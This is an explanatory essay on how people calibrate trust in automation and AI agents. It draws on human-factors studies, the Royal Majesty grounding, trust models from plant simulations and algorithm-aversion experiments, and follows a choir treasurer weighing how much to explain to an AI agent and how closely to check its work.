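# Trust in AI and the effort of explaining a task: how people learn what to delegate

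## Trust, reliance and task context

Human-factors researchers study how people work with machines. In studying trust in automation, they want to know when people let a machine do a job, when they refuse to, and how often they choose badly. They began with autopilots, control rooms and alarms. The same questions now come up with AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to do things like run code, edit files or send messages.

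Suppose the volunteer treasurer of a choir has a year of bank statements and owes the members a set of accounts by Friday. An agent could probably draw them up. The treasurer first has to decide whether to hand the job over (researchers call handing over all or part of a task "delegation"). The next decision is how much to explain, because the agent can't tell from the statements that the March payment for the rehearsal hall covers two years, or that the auditor insists on last year's layout. Once the accounts come back, the treasurer also has to decide how closely to check them. Glancing at the totals takes a minute, but checking every line against the statements might take longer than doing the job by hand.

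How much effort the treasurer puts into this depends on the results they expect, and they learn what to expect largely from the last few things they tried. Researchers have studied whether people learn this well, in work ranging from simulated industrial plants in the 1980s and 1990s to coding agents in 2026.

### An attitude and a behaviour

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. "Vulnerable" means that the person could lose something by trusting the agent, as the treasurer could if the figures presented to the choir were wrong.

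Reliance is the act of using a system or accepting what it produces. Some earlier researchers defined trust as a willingness to take a risk on someone, or even as the risky act itself. Lee and See separate trust from reliance using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, so other factors can affect whether it leads to reliance. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or switching it on may take more effort than it saves. People also weigh their trust in the machine against their confidence in themselves.

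A researcher who only counts how often people use a system therefore can't tell whether those who rarely use it distrust it or are in a hurry, and one who only hands out questionnaires can't tell what people will do. In an early experiment described in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024), Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that offers advice in a specialist field. The information brought people's confidence closer to the system's real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Thirty years later, Mehrotra and colleagues still find no agreed definition of "appropriate trust", and they report that it continues to be confused with appropriate reliance.

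Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They plot trust against capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. The graph requires trust and capability to share a scale, but it is hard to say what percentage of correct answers should correspond to a 5 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire. It is easier to see whether trust rises when the system gets better and falls when it gets worse.

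Trust can also suit a system overall but be wrong for one of its parts or at a given moment. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it differs between parts of a system, as when the treasurer trusts the agent's addition but not its guesses about which payments were donations. They call it temporally specific when it changes as the system's abilities change from one moment to the next.

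Lee and See name three bases for such trust, which they call performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done so far. If the treasurer has watched the agent sort January and February correctly, that is a basis for letting it do March. Process is how the automation works. The treasurer may know that the agent adds up by running a program, and so trust the totals before checking any of them. Purpose is why the designers built the automation and whether the present job falls within what they intended. Someone might prefer a product designed for bookkeeping to a general-purpose one without having seen either at work.

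People also infer one basis for trust from another, for instance when they conclude from a good record that the method must be sound. Lee and See argue that trust with several bases tends to hold up, while trust with only one is volatile. The studies they cite are about trust between people, so applying this to machines is a reasonable guess rather than a finding. If it is right, new users' trust in AI agents is likely to be volatile. Hardly anyone can inspect how a language model (the kind of AI system, trained on text, that underlies most of these agents) arrives at its output, so new users rely heavily on its performance, and they have seen little of that.

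### Misuse and disuse

In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley named the two ways of getting reliance wrong. Misuse, or overreliance, is relying on a system where it is not good enough. Disuse, or neglect, is not relying on a system where it is good enough. Misuse in this sense does not imply malice, though the word often does in discussions of criminals and AI.

Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse most often to false alarms. When faults are rare, most alarms can be false even if the system is accurate. Suppose an alarm catches every fault and goes off wrongly in only 1% of healthy checks. If there is one fault in every thousand checks, the alarm will sound about eleven times per thousand checks, and ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is right that it is usually false, but will also ignore it when the fault is real.

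The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a standard example of misuse. It left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the voyage. About 52 minutes out, the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and compass heading. The manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to detect the switch, so it kept steering by those estimates and no longer corrected for wind or current. By the following evening, the ship was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, and it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

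The crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, according to the NTSB (Lee and See say 24). The GPS receiver chirped for one second when it changed mode, and from then on it displayed the letters DR and SOL on a small screen in the chart room behind the officers' console. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, as the captain required, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver, so the plot was bound to agree with it. An alarm for bad position data compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, but it never went off because both positions were now calculated in the same way from the same inputs. A separate radio receiver showed the right position when the ship grounded, but the crew used it mainly as a backup.

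On the last evening the second officer failed to spot a buoy that should have marked the route. He told the captain he had seen it, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights to port, and then blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports but did nothing.

The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought the officers may have concluded that they didn't need a second source of position. That was not an absurd judgement about the system in general. But their trust lacked temporal specificity, because it did not change when the system's condition did. It also rested on little except the system's past performance. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, the company had not bought the manufacturer's training, and the second officer had learned the system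 by reading manuals and by watching and practising under supervision in routine conditions. He had probably had very little experience of malfunctions.

The NTSB's finding of probable cause lists poor training and poor design alongside the officers' overreliance. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for this kind of failure, in which designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on human performance. They note that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. The case is limited as evidence about trust because nobody measured the officers' trust. The investigators inferred it from what the officers did and from what they said afterwards.

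Laboratory work suggests that the same sort of aid can lead to either misuse or disuse. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and said whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. A "contrast detector" also gave an answer. In one study, the students saw the detector's answer before giving their own, and they were wrong 27% of the time when it was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. The researchers interpreted this as more misuse than disuse.

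In other studies the students answered first and saw the detector's verdict afterwards. At the end they could choose whether a small reward, cafeteria coupons for correct answers on ten random pictures, would depend on their own answers or the detector's. Of those who had learned that the detector did far better than they had, 81% still chose their own, a clear case of disuse. Besides the order of events, the studies also differed in what they measured: the first looked at answers picture by picture, and the later ones at a single choice about payment. In one of the experiments, only 23% of students explained their choice by saying they trusted the detector less than themselves. Others thought it fairer that their reward should depend on their own work, which is a reason not to rely on the detector even if they trusted it.

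### The cost of explaining a task

Task context is what a person has to tell a system before it can do a task well: the goals, the constraints, the background, and what counts as done. For the choir's accounts, it includes the auditor's layout and the double payment for the hall. Upfront context cost is the time and effort the person spends explaining this context before the system starts work.

A similar idea appeared earlier in research on autopilots. Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, analysed an experiment in which people flew a simulated scout helicopter while typing commands to four others. The designers supplied an autopilot and expected people flying alone to switch it on whenever they had to type. None of the five solo pilots did. Two left it on almost all the time, one hardly used it, and two switched it on and off in a pattern unrelated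 to their typing.

Kirlik's explanation starts with a stopwatch. Engaging the autopilot took between 5 and 10 seconds, and the typing it was meant to cover took between 5 and 15. So the set-up took anywhere from a third of the time it bought to twice that time. Some of the typed commands were urgent as well, and a delay could cost the pilot a helicopter. Kirlik built a mathematical model of the best strategy under such conditions, and it suggested that many of the pilots may have been right not to use the autopilot as its designers intended. Five pilots are very few, and Kirlik could not establish why the two who switched modes did so when they did. (Kirlik also uses the phrase "task context", but for the other jobs competing for the operator's attention.)

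Despite the small numbers, the point holds that apparent disuse may be sensible once the effort of handing over a task is counted. Kirlik gives the example of multiplying 28 by 34: a computer does it millions of times faster than a person, but not if the person has to write the program first. When set-up takes a lot of effort, people can also get stuck with whatever they chose at the start. Dzindolet and colleagues, following Parasuraman and Riley, expect this to encourage misuse among people who began with the automation on and disuse among people who began by hand.

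With an autopilot, however, the designers have already decided what the user must supply. The helicopter pilots had to enter a destination and press a button, which could be tedious, but they had little reason to wonder whether they had explained the destination well enough. Someone using a language model or an agent writes the request in ordinary language, without a form that lists what to include. The treasurer has to guess which facts the agent lacks, and people often forget to mention the facts they know best.

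This makes failure harder to interpret. If the accounts come back with the hall payment in the wrong year, perhaps the agent is bad at accounts, or perhaps nobody told it about the two years. The first would be a reason to stop delegating, and the second a reason to explain more next time. The two look the same to the treasurer, who has to put more effort into a system that has just disappointed to tell them apart. A treasurer who expects little may also write a short request, get a poor result and take it as confirmation, though it would be rather weak evidence of what the agent can do with a proper explanation.

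Older automation had this problem too. Dzindolet and colleagues open with the American Airlines jet that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew had typed part of the code for a navigation beacon into the flight computer and picked the first match on its list. That was a beacon at Bogotá, behind them, and the computer began to turn the aircraft towards it. It had correctly carried out a wrong instruction. But that instruction was only a few characters long, and investigators could say which ones were at fault. A request to an AI for a set of accounts can run to a page, and it may go wrong because a sentence is missing.

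Judging whether a group of users has learned well requires knowing what they saw the system do, what they concluded from it, what they did next, and whether that matched what the system could do. Records of use can show fairly well what users saw and did. Finding out what they concluded usually means asking them, and they may describe their thinking as more orderly than it was. Finding out what the system could do requires a test that doesn't depend on the users' own requests, because otherwise a poor explanation will be mistaken for a poor system. The test also needs a date, because a system can change without its users noticing. The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS got worse without its officers noticing, and an AI system can improve unnoticed, so a treasurer who was right to give up on an agent in the spring may be wrong to avoid it by the autumn.

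## Plant operators deciding when to hand over control

A simulated industrial plant provides nearly all of this at once. The experimenter decides what the automation can do and when it fails, the computer logs every switch between manual and automatic control, and the operator can stop every few minutes to rate how much they trust the equipment. Bonnie Muir ran experiments of this kind with the psychologist Neville Moray in the 1980s, and John Lee did so with him a few years later.

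### A dairy on a screen

Muir's plant pasteurised milk. Thirty years later, Jieun Lee reprogrammed it to repeat the experiments for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). In this version, raw milk runs into a vat, and a pump pushes it through a heater to a valve. Milk between 70 and 85°C goes on to the output, cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk, which has burned, goes to waste. The operator tries to pasteurise as much as possible without letting the vat run dry, which would shut the plant down.

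The operator sets the steam for the heater by hand but can run the pump manually or automatically. In manual mode the operator types in a target rate, while in automatic mode a controller matches the pump to the flow of milk coming in. Operators can switch between the two at any time. Lee and Moray's plant made orange juice instead and had three automatic controllers.

Faults could affect the pump or its display. The pump might run at the rate the operator requested, run 10% too fast, or vary at random around the requested rate. The display might be right, read 10% too high, or waver. Every operator worked through all nine combinations. After each run, they answered a questionnaire by marking a 100 mm line. One question was "To what extent do you trust the pump?"

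Muir and Moray (1996) found that operators used automation they trusted and preferred to do the job by hand when they distrusted it. They also monitored trusted automation less. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, likewise found that operators checked untrusted controllers more often. Dividing attention this way is reasonable, but it makes people least likely to notice a fault in the equipment they trust most, as happened on the *Royal Majesty*.

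### Muir's stages of trust

Muir proposed in 1987, and at greater length in 1994, that trust in a machine grows much as trust between people does. She drew on psychologists who had studied close relationships. In their account, people first find a partner's behaviour predictable, then decide that the partner is a dependable person, and finally have faith in them. For a machine, predictability means that it acts consistently in a given situation. Dependability means that the operator can count on the machine as a whole. Faith is the expectation that it will handle new situations.

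Each stage in this order goes further beyond what the operator has seen. To test the order, Muir and Moray asked operators to rate the pump on all three qualities and to rate their overall trust in it, then looked at which quality best predicted overall trust as operators gained experience. They found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor at first, then dependability, and later predictability. Perhaps newcomers have seen too little of the pump to judge its consistency, and have to rely on a general expectation about equipment of that kind.

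Jieun Lee repeated the experiment and found neither order. Twelve students took part, but three let the plant crash, which left nine in the analysis. Dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at all four points tested, from the first try of the automatic pump to the main experiment, and accounted for between 86% and 92% of the variation. A further replication with engineering students had mostly the same results.

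Nine people is a very small sample for ranking three ratings that tend to rise and fall together. The wording may also have favoured dependability. "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?" is nearly the same question as whether you trust it, while the predictability question was about the pump's moment-to-moment behaviour. The replication is therefore better evidence against a fixed order than for dependability as the foundation of trust. Ethnographers, who study people in their everyday lives, object to stage models for other reasons.

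### How trust falls and returns

In Lee and Moray's 1992 study, participants ran the juice plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. Some faults were brief and others continued. During a fault, the plant delivered more or less than the participant had asked for, by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35%. A participant who asked for 14 units during a 30% fault might get about 10, or about 18.

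Trust fell when a fault appeared, and the effects spread over several trials. According to Jieun Lee's summary of the study, trust was lowest when the fault first occurred, then partly recovered even if the fault continued. Operators who trusted a faulty plant more on the tenth trial than on the first may have learned how the fault behaved and how to work around it, so their increased trust was not necessarily careless.

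Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that both Lee and Moray reviewed, give the coefficients. With the products multiplied out, and with the noise term that Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, include, it is:

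T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) + a(t)

Here t is the current trial and t−1 the one before it. T is trust, on a scale from 1 to 10. F is the size of the fault, coded 0 for no fault, 1 for 15%, 2 for 20%, 3 for 30% and 4 for 35%. P is the performance of the operator and the plant together, as a percentage of the best possible. The last term, a(t), is random noise, which covers anything else that affected trust on that trial.

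Because of the first term, a little over half of any rise or fall in trust carries over to the next trial, about a third to the one after that, and so on. Raeth and Reising report Moray's explanation that the model includes only one previous trial because adding earlier ones did not improve the fit. Older faults can still affect trust, but only through the trust that the operator brings from the last trial.

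F(t−1) has a plus sign because T(t−1) already includes the full drop in trust from the previous fault, and operators carried only part of that drop forward.

Suppose a 30% fault occurs on one trial and performance stays the same. Trust drops by 0.740 × 3, or about 2.2 points. On the next trial, with the fault gone, trust is only 0.4 points below where it started, and on the trial after that, 0.2 points below. If the fault continues instead, trust is down by 2.2 points, then 2.6, then 2.8, and levels off about 3.1 points below its starting value.

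The equation implies that trust recovers rather quickly from an isolated fault, although trust is commonly described as slow to rebuild. But a real fault usually lowers performance too. A 10-point drop in performance immediately reduces trust by another 0.6 points, and by about 1.1 points in the end if the drop lasts. These drops in performance may explain much of the slow recovery. Under the equation, trust can recover during a continuing fault only if performance improves, which would fit operators who were learning to cope.

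The equation is a safer guide to changes in trust than to its level. For a faultless plant running at 100%, the coefficients give a trust of 11.4 out of 10. The equation also covers only a limited range of failures. The worst average fault in the experiments was 35%, so Raeth and Reising, who wanted to use the equation for fighter pilots, had to invent a code for total breakdown. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model doesn't explain why these influences should simply add up, and may not apply outside the experiment that produced it.

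### Trust against self-confidence

An operator's decision to hand over control depends on their confidence in their own skill as well as their trust in the automation. Someone who rates their trust in the automatic pump at 6 out of 10 might sensibly use it if they are bad with the manual controls, but leave it off if they are good with them. In 1994, Lee and Moray therefore also asked operators to rate their self-confidence, meaning their confidence in their ability to run the plant by hand. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016) state the resulting rule that people will often forgo automation when their confidence in doing a task exceeds their trust in the automation, and tend to switch it on when their trust is greater.

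They don't switch the moment the balance tips, however. What they did last time pulls on what they do next, which researchers call inertia. Gao and Lee wrote this into a later model, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe. In words:

new preference for automation = (1 − s) × old preference + s × d + noise

The difference d is how much better automatic control now looks than manual control, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly the old preference fades. In a simple example with invented numbers, d is trust minus self-confidence, s is 0.3 and there is no noise. An operator with a self-confidence of 7 and a trust of 5 is running the pump by hand, with a preference of −2. Engineers then repair the controller, and the operator's trust rises to 8, so d is +1. On the next trial the preference is 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 1 = −1.1. On the following trials it is −0.47,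 −0.03 and +0.28. The operator's trust in the controller exceeds their self-confidence from the first of these trials, but they do not switch to automatic control until the fourth, when the preference becomes positive.

Trust would not always rise so easily. An operator who works by hand sees how well the pump responds to commands, but not what the automatic controller would have done. Unless someone announces the repair, the operator may have no reason to try automatic control again. Distrust can last because it stops people from collecting the evidence that would correct it, whereas an operator who trusts the controller too much at least has a chance of seeing it fail.

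In John Lee's dissertation, a time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and a personal bias for each operator accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. In a further experiment, these biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation. The model fits well, but the bias terms make it hard to tell how much of the fit comes from operators weighing trust against self-confidence and how much from some operators just liking automatic control.

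Some evidence suggests that the second part can be large. In Jieun Lee's replication of Muir and Moray, three of the nine operators never used the automatic pump and three always used it. On average, operators spent between 60% and 68% of the time in automatic mode in all nine versions of the plant, whatever was wrong with the pump or the display. A wavering display lowered trust from about 83 to 75 out of 100, so some operators had noticed a problem, but most of them carried on as before. Perhaps the faults were too small to be worth the effort of switching.

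People delegate to other people in a similar way. *The dynamics of trust* compares automation with human partners in a simulated process-control task. It reports the same kind of relationship between trust and how people allocated tasks, but weaker with human partners.

### Drivers who knew what might go wrong

Kraus and colleagues (2019), whose study Jieun Lee also reviews, examined trust in an automated car on a simulated motorway, a setting closer to ordinary life than a plant run by trained operators. The 31 people in their first experiment played Tetris while the car drove and overtook, and they repeatedly rated their trust from 1 to 7. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned midway. It gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road, and the driver had to take over for a while.

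In that group, average trust was 4.6 before anyone had used the car and 5.7 just before the malfunction. It fell to 5.1 afterwards, returned to 5.7 after one more automated overtaking manoeuvre, and reached 6.0 a little later. By then the drivers trusted the car about as much as those who had seen no malfunction.

Trust recovered more completely than in the juice plant. The car had handled its own failure safely and then worked properly again, whereas Lee and Moray's operators sometimes had to work with a continuing fault. The car also sometimes asked drivers to take over because it had reached the limits of what it was designed for. Trust dipped after the first such request and then recovered. It fell again after the second, near the end of the drive, and was still down at the last measurement.

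In a second experiment, with 47 people, the researchers warned some drivers that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and let them experience a malfunction during practice. They told the others only that the car had a safe mode. When the car later malfunctioned, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among the unwarned drivers and from 5.75 to 5.67 among the warned ones. The warning did not significantly lower initial trust.

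The two groups that met the malfunction had only 11 and 12 members, and the researchers tested for a dip in trust in each group separately, not whether one dip was larger than the other. The warned drivers had also received both an explanation and a rehearsal. The first experiment helps a little to separate the two, because everyone in it had rehearsed a malfunction without any explanation, and their trust still fell when the real one came. So the explanation probably helped sustain the warned drivers' trust. A driver who knows why the car stopped can attribute the failure to how it handles white lorries rather than to the whole car, which is the functional specificity that Lee and See recommend.

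It is harder to say whether trust ought to have recovered. The simulated route was 23 miles long, and a real car that broke down once every 23 miles would deserve very little trust. But the drivers may have reasonably guessed that an experiment would include more trouble than a normal journey. The ratings show that trust recovered, but not whether it reached the right level.

### Automation that needed no instructions

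Neither the plant operators nor the drivers had to explain the job. Designers had already built the goal into the pump controller and motorway driving into the car. Handing over control took a command or a touch on a screen, so the upfront effort of providing context was close to zero, lower even than for Kirlik's helicopter pilots.

This made failures much easier to learn from. If the pump ran 30% too fast, the operator could blame the pump. In Lee and Moray's equation, the fault F comes entirely from the machine, and the experimenters knew its size because they had set it. With the choir's accounts, the treasurer may have caused part of F.

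The automation's competence was also fixed, apart from the faults that the experimenters switched on and off. Nothing the operators told the controller could improve it, so they could learn its abilities by watching. Someone who delegates to an AI agent may get better results over time, either because the company has updated the model or because they have learned to write a fuller request. Self-confidence can then affect delegation in two ways. A treasurer who is confident about doing the accounts has a reason to keep the job, but confidence about explaining the accounts is a reason to hand it over. Lee and Moray had no need to ask operators how confident they were about explaining the task.

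The experiments were also short. Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, note that studies of trust in automation typically last hours or days. Lee and Moray's experiment lasted three days, which was enough for 60 ratings, each made soon after a trial with a measurable output, whereas a treasurer who delegates the accounts once a year would need 60 years to make as many.

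## Forecasters who drop an algorithm after seeing it err

The pump controllers in the simulated plants worked properly until an experimenter introduced a fault. In contrast, a model that predicts how well students will do is at least slightly wrong about nearly all of them, and so is a person. The choice between them should depend on which makes larger errors, so an error by one is not in itself a reason to switch to the other.

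Statistical formulas usually predict more accurately than people do. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than people on average. Yet people often choose the human prediction. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) use the title term for choosing human judgement over a more accurate algorithm, and argue that people do this largely because they have seen the algorithm err. They use "algorithm" to mean any evidence-based forecasting rule, however simple.

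### Betting on a model or a person

In the first of five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played a business school admissions officer. They read eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the percentile at which the applicant would finish among classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kinds of facts and told everyone that "thoughtful analysts" had put it together.

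One group made practice forecasts for 15 applicants and saw how far off those forecasts were. Another only saw the model's forecasts next to the true results. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose either their own forecasts or the model's for all of the next ten applicants, and was paid a dollar for each chosen forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

The model was slightly more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 23 percentiles against their 27. Studies 3a and 3b, run online with 410 and 1,036 people, used a task on which the gap was wider. Participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by how many airline passengers departed from them. They missed by more than 8 ranks on average, and the model missed by a little over 4.

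Two teaching pages, *An example data analysis* for Study 1 and *Reproducing the original findings* for Study 3b, rerun the analysis on the original data and give the number of people who chose the model.

| What people had seen | Chose the model, business students (Study 1) | Chose the model, airline passengers (Study 3b) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 65% of 91 | 54% of 267 |
| Their own forecasts | 63% of 90 | 60% of 261 |
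| The model's forecasts | 26% of 90 | 44% of 253 |
| Both | 23% of 90 | 42% of 255 |

People who had seen the model make forecasts were much less likely to bet on it, while seeing their own errors made little difference. Studies 3a and 4 found the same pattern. In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1, so pride in their own forecasts can't be the whole explanation.

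All 206 people in Study 2 saw both forecasters, and the researchers varied the rule for paying participants. The aversion to the model appeared under every payment rule, but fewer people chose the model when a forecast only had to be within 20 percentiles of the correct answer. The easier target raised participants' confidence in themselves without changing their confidence in the model.

Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. Even these participants were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it forecast, although in Study 3a the difference was too small to rule out chance.

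### A better opinion and a worse decision

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In all four studies that tested this, confidence in the model fell after people watched it forecast. Confidence in the human fell only in Study 4, where the human was a stranger. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. They did not match the mistakes one by one, but the human's were larger on average, which should have lowered confidence in the human more.

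Participants were right to lose some confidence in the model. Study 1's control group guessed that it would come within 5 percentiles 47% of the time. Those who had seen both forecasters guessed 37%, but the model did so only about 18% of the time. Its average error of 23 percentiles can't have looked impressive, since answering "50th" for every applicant would give an average error of about 25 if the results were evenly spread.

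Experience gave people a more accurate opinion of the model but made their decisions worse, because they still overestimated themselves. The group that saw both guessed that their own forecasts would come within 5 percentiles 32% of the time, but the average participant managed about 14%. They expected the model to do slightly better than they would, yet 77% of them bet on themselves. In the plant experiments, operators tended to use automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence. Across these five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

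Participants in every group thought the model was more likely than a human to be exactly right, so the ratings don't support the explanation that people drop the algorithm because they want a perfect forecast and think only a human could produce one. Participants did think humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In Study 2, however, people's average error fell only from 29.1 percentiles in the practice round to 28.6 in the paid one.

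Before seeing any of the model's forecasts, 65% of the control group in Study 1 preferred them to their own, so the results don't show a general dislike of machines. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes aversion that comes from beliefs about an algorithm's ability from aversion that comes from finding it unpleasant to choose one. People with the second kind should avoid the model from the start, but these participants turned against it after seeing how it performed. Beliefs may not explain all of the aversion, though, because seeing the model forecast still reduced the number who chose it after the researchers controlled for differences in confidence.

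### A little control

The same researchers then looked for a way to keep people using an imperfect model. In the first experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people predicted how high-school students had scored on a maths test. The researchers told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the forecasts unchanged or not use them at all, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule half the forecasts completely.

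Very little control was enough to produce this effect. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. The share was 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles or up to 5, and 68% when the limit was 2. Those with a limit of 2 adjusted the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

In both experiments, people who could adjust the model's forecasts were more accurate because more of them used the model, though the adjustments themselves did little to improve accuracy. In a third experiment, the researchers assigned 818 people to a method for the first round. People who had to accept the model's forecasts did about as well as those who could move them by up to 10 percentiles, and better than those who could change them freely.

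In the second round, participants could choose a method. The average error was 18.2 percentiles for people who used the model's forecasts unchanged, 17.9 for those who adjusted them within the limit, 20.3 for those who adjusted them freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own judgement. In an airline experiment in an earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, far more people chose the model when they could change half its forecasts without limit, but as a group they were no more accurate than people who couldn't change it.

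Still, more than 80% of each group in the third experiment used the model in some form in the second round, after learning how far off their first forecasts had been. Control seems to help people keep using a system they know is imperfect. The effect also applies to forecasts made by people. In a supplementary experiment, letting people adjust forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

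Someone who writes requests to an AI agent has much more control than this. The treasurer can rewrite the request, add a missing fact or correct the finished accounts, and so may be slower to give up on the agent. The treasurer's changes are also more likely to be useful. The forecasters had little to add because they had the same facts as the model, but the treasurer knows that the hall payment covers two years. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments can improve a forecast when the person has important information the algorithm lacks.

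But those experiments gave people control over the output, whereas a request is an input. In 2021, Jung and Seiter repeated the airline task and let some participants choose which data the model would use, which is closer to making a request. Having this choice did not make people more willing to rely on the model, although time pressure did. Choosing variables is very different from explaining a task in one's own words, so the result is only a reason not to assume that every kind of control increases reliance.

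Control over an algorithm can also encourage people to rely on one that performs poorly. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao had people forecast stock prices and let them change the algorithm's forecast as much as they liked. Without a practice stage, participants relied on good and bad algorithms about equally.

### People who prefer the algorithm

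Many later writers cited the 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, object to that reading and report experiments that point the other way. In one, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some read that it was the average guess of earlier participants and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved:

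weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the other people. Someone who began at 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice but only to 149 on the same advice from people. The algorithm also had more influence when participants predicted the chart positions of songs, and even when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive. The researchers asked 119 academics to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected the opposite.

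The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, nobody in their experiments saw the algorithm make a mistake before deciding how much to rely on it, so their participants resemble the control groups in the 2015 studies, who also mostly chose the model.

People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it is compared with. Using the airline materials, again without feedback, Logg and colleagues found that 88% of people preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. Studies that make people choose between an algorithm and themselves therefore measure their attachment to their own judgement as well as their opinion of the algorithm. In the soldier-spotting study described by Dzindolet and colleagues, most students turned down a detector that had beaten them, after seeing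 its record and with their own answers as the alternative.

Expertise may strengthen that attachment. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. Their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who received the same advice from an algorithm.

Recent reviews find that whether people prefer AI or a human depends on the task. Lu and colleagues combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan (2025), they found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and don't think the decision calls for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer the human. That would help explain why people may at first be more willing to trust a model that ranks states by airline traffic than an AI doctor.

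*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of consumer research with 76,142 participants, finds a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It also reports that the aversion is smaller in more realistic studies and has shrunk almost to nothing in the most recent years. If that trend is real, a general reluctance to use AI explains less and less of the remaining disuse.

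However, both reviews mainly cover whether people prefer AI or humans, not what happens after they see an error. There is fairly little evidence on the latter. *Replication report resources* describes Jung and Seiter's experiment as the only published replication of Study 3b. It found a similar drop of around 14 percentage points. The 40-point drop in Study 1 came from one laboratory sample of 361 people, which is a weak basis for expecting an effect that large elsewhere.

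### When it makes sense to quit

People in the 2015 studies were usually wrong to drop the model. They had 10 or 15 results to judge by, and their only alternative was a worse forecaster. Those who had watched only the model couldn't have known the alternative was worse, but most of those who had watched both had seen the model do better. Using the model would also have taken no effort.

Wanting an occasional excellent forecast is a better reason to choose the human. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, who suggest that people will accept a greater risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones. This can be sensible if a forecast is useful only when it falls within 5 percentiles. A person who is exactly right one time in three and far off otherwise is then a better choice than a model that always misses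 by 10. But this reasoning does not justify choosing the human in Study 1, because the model also came within 5 percentiles more often than people did.

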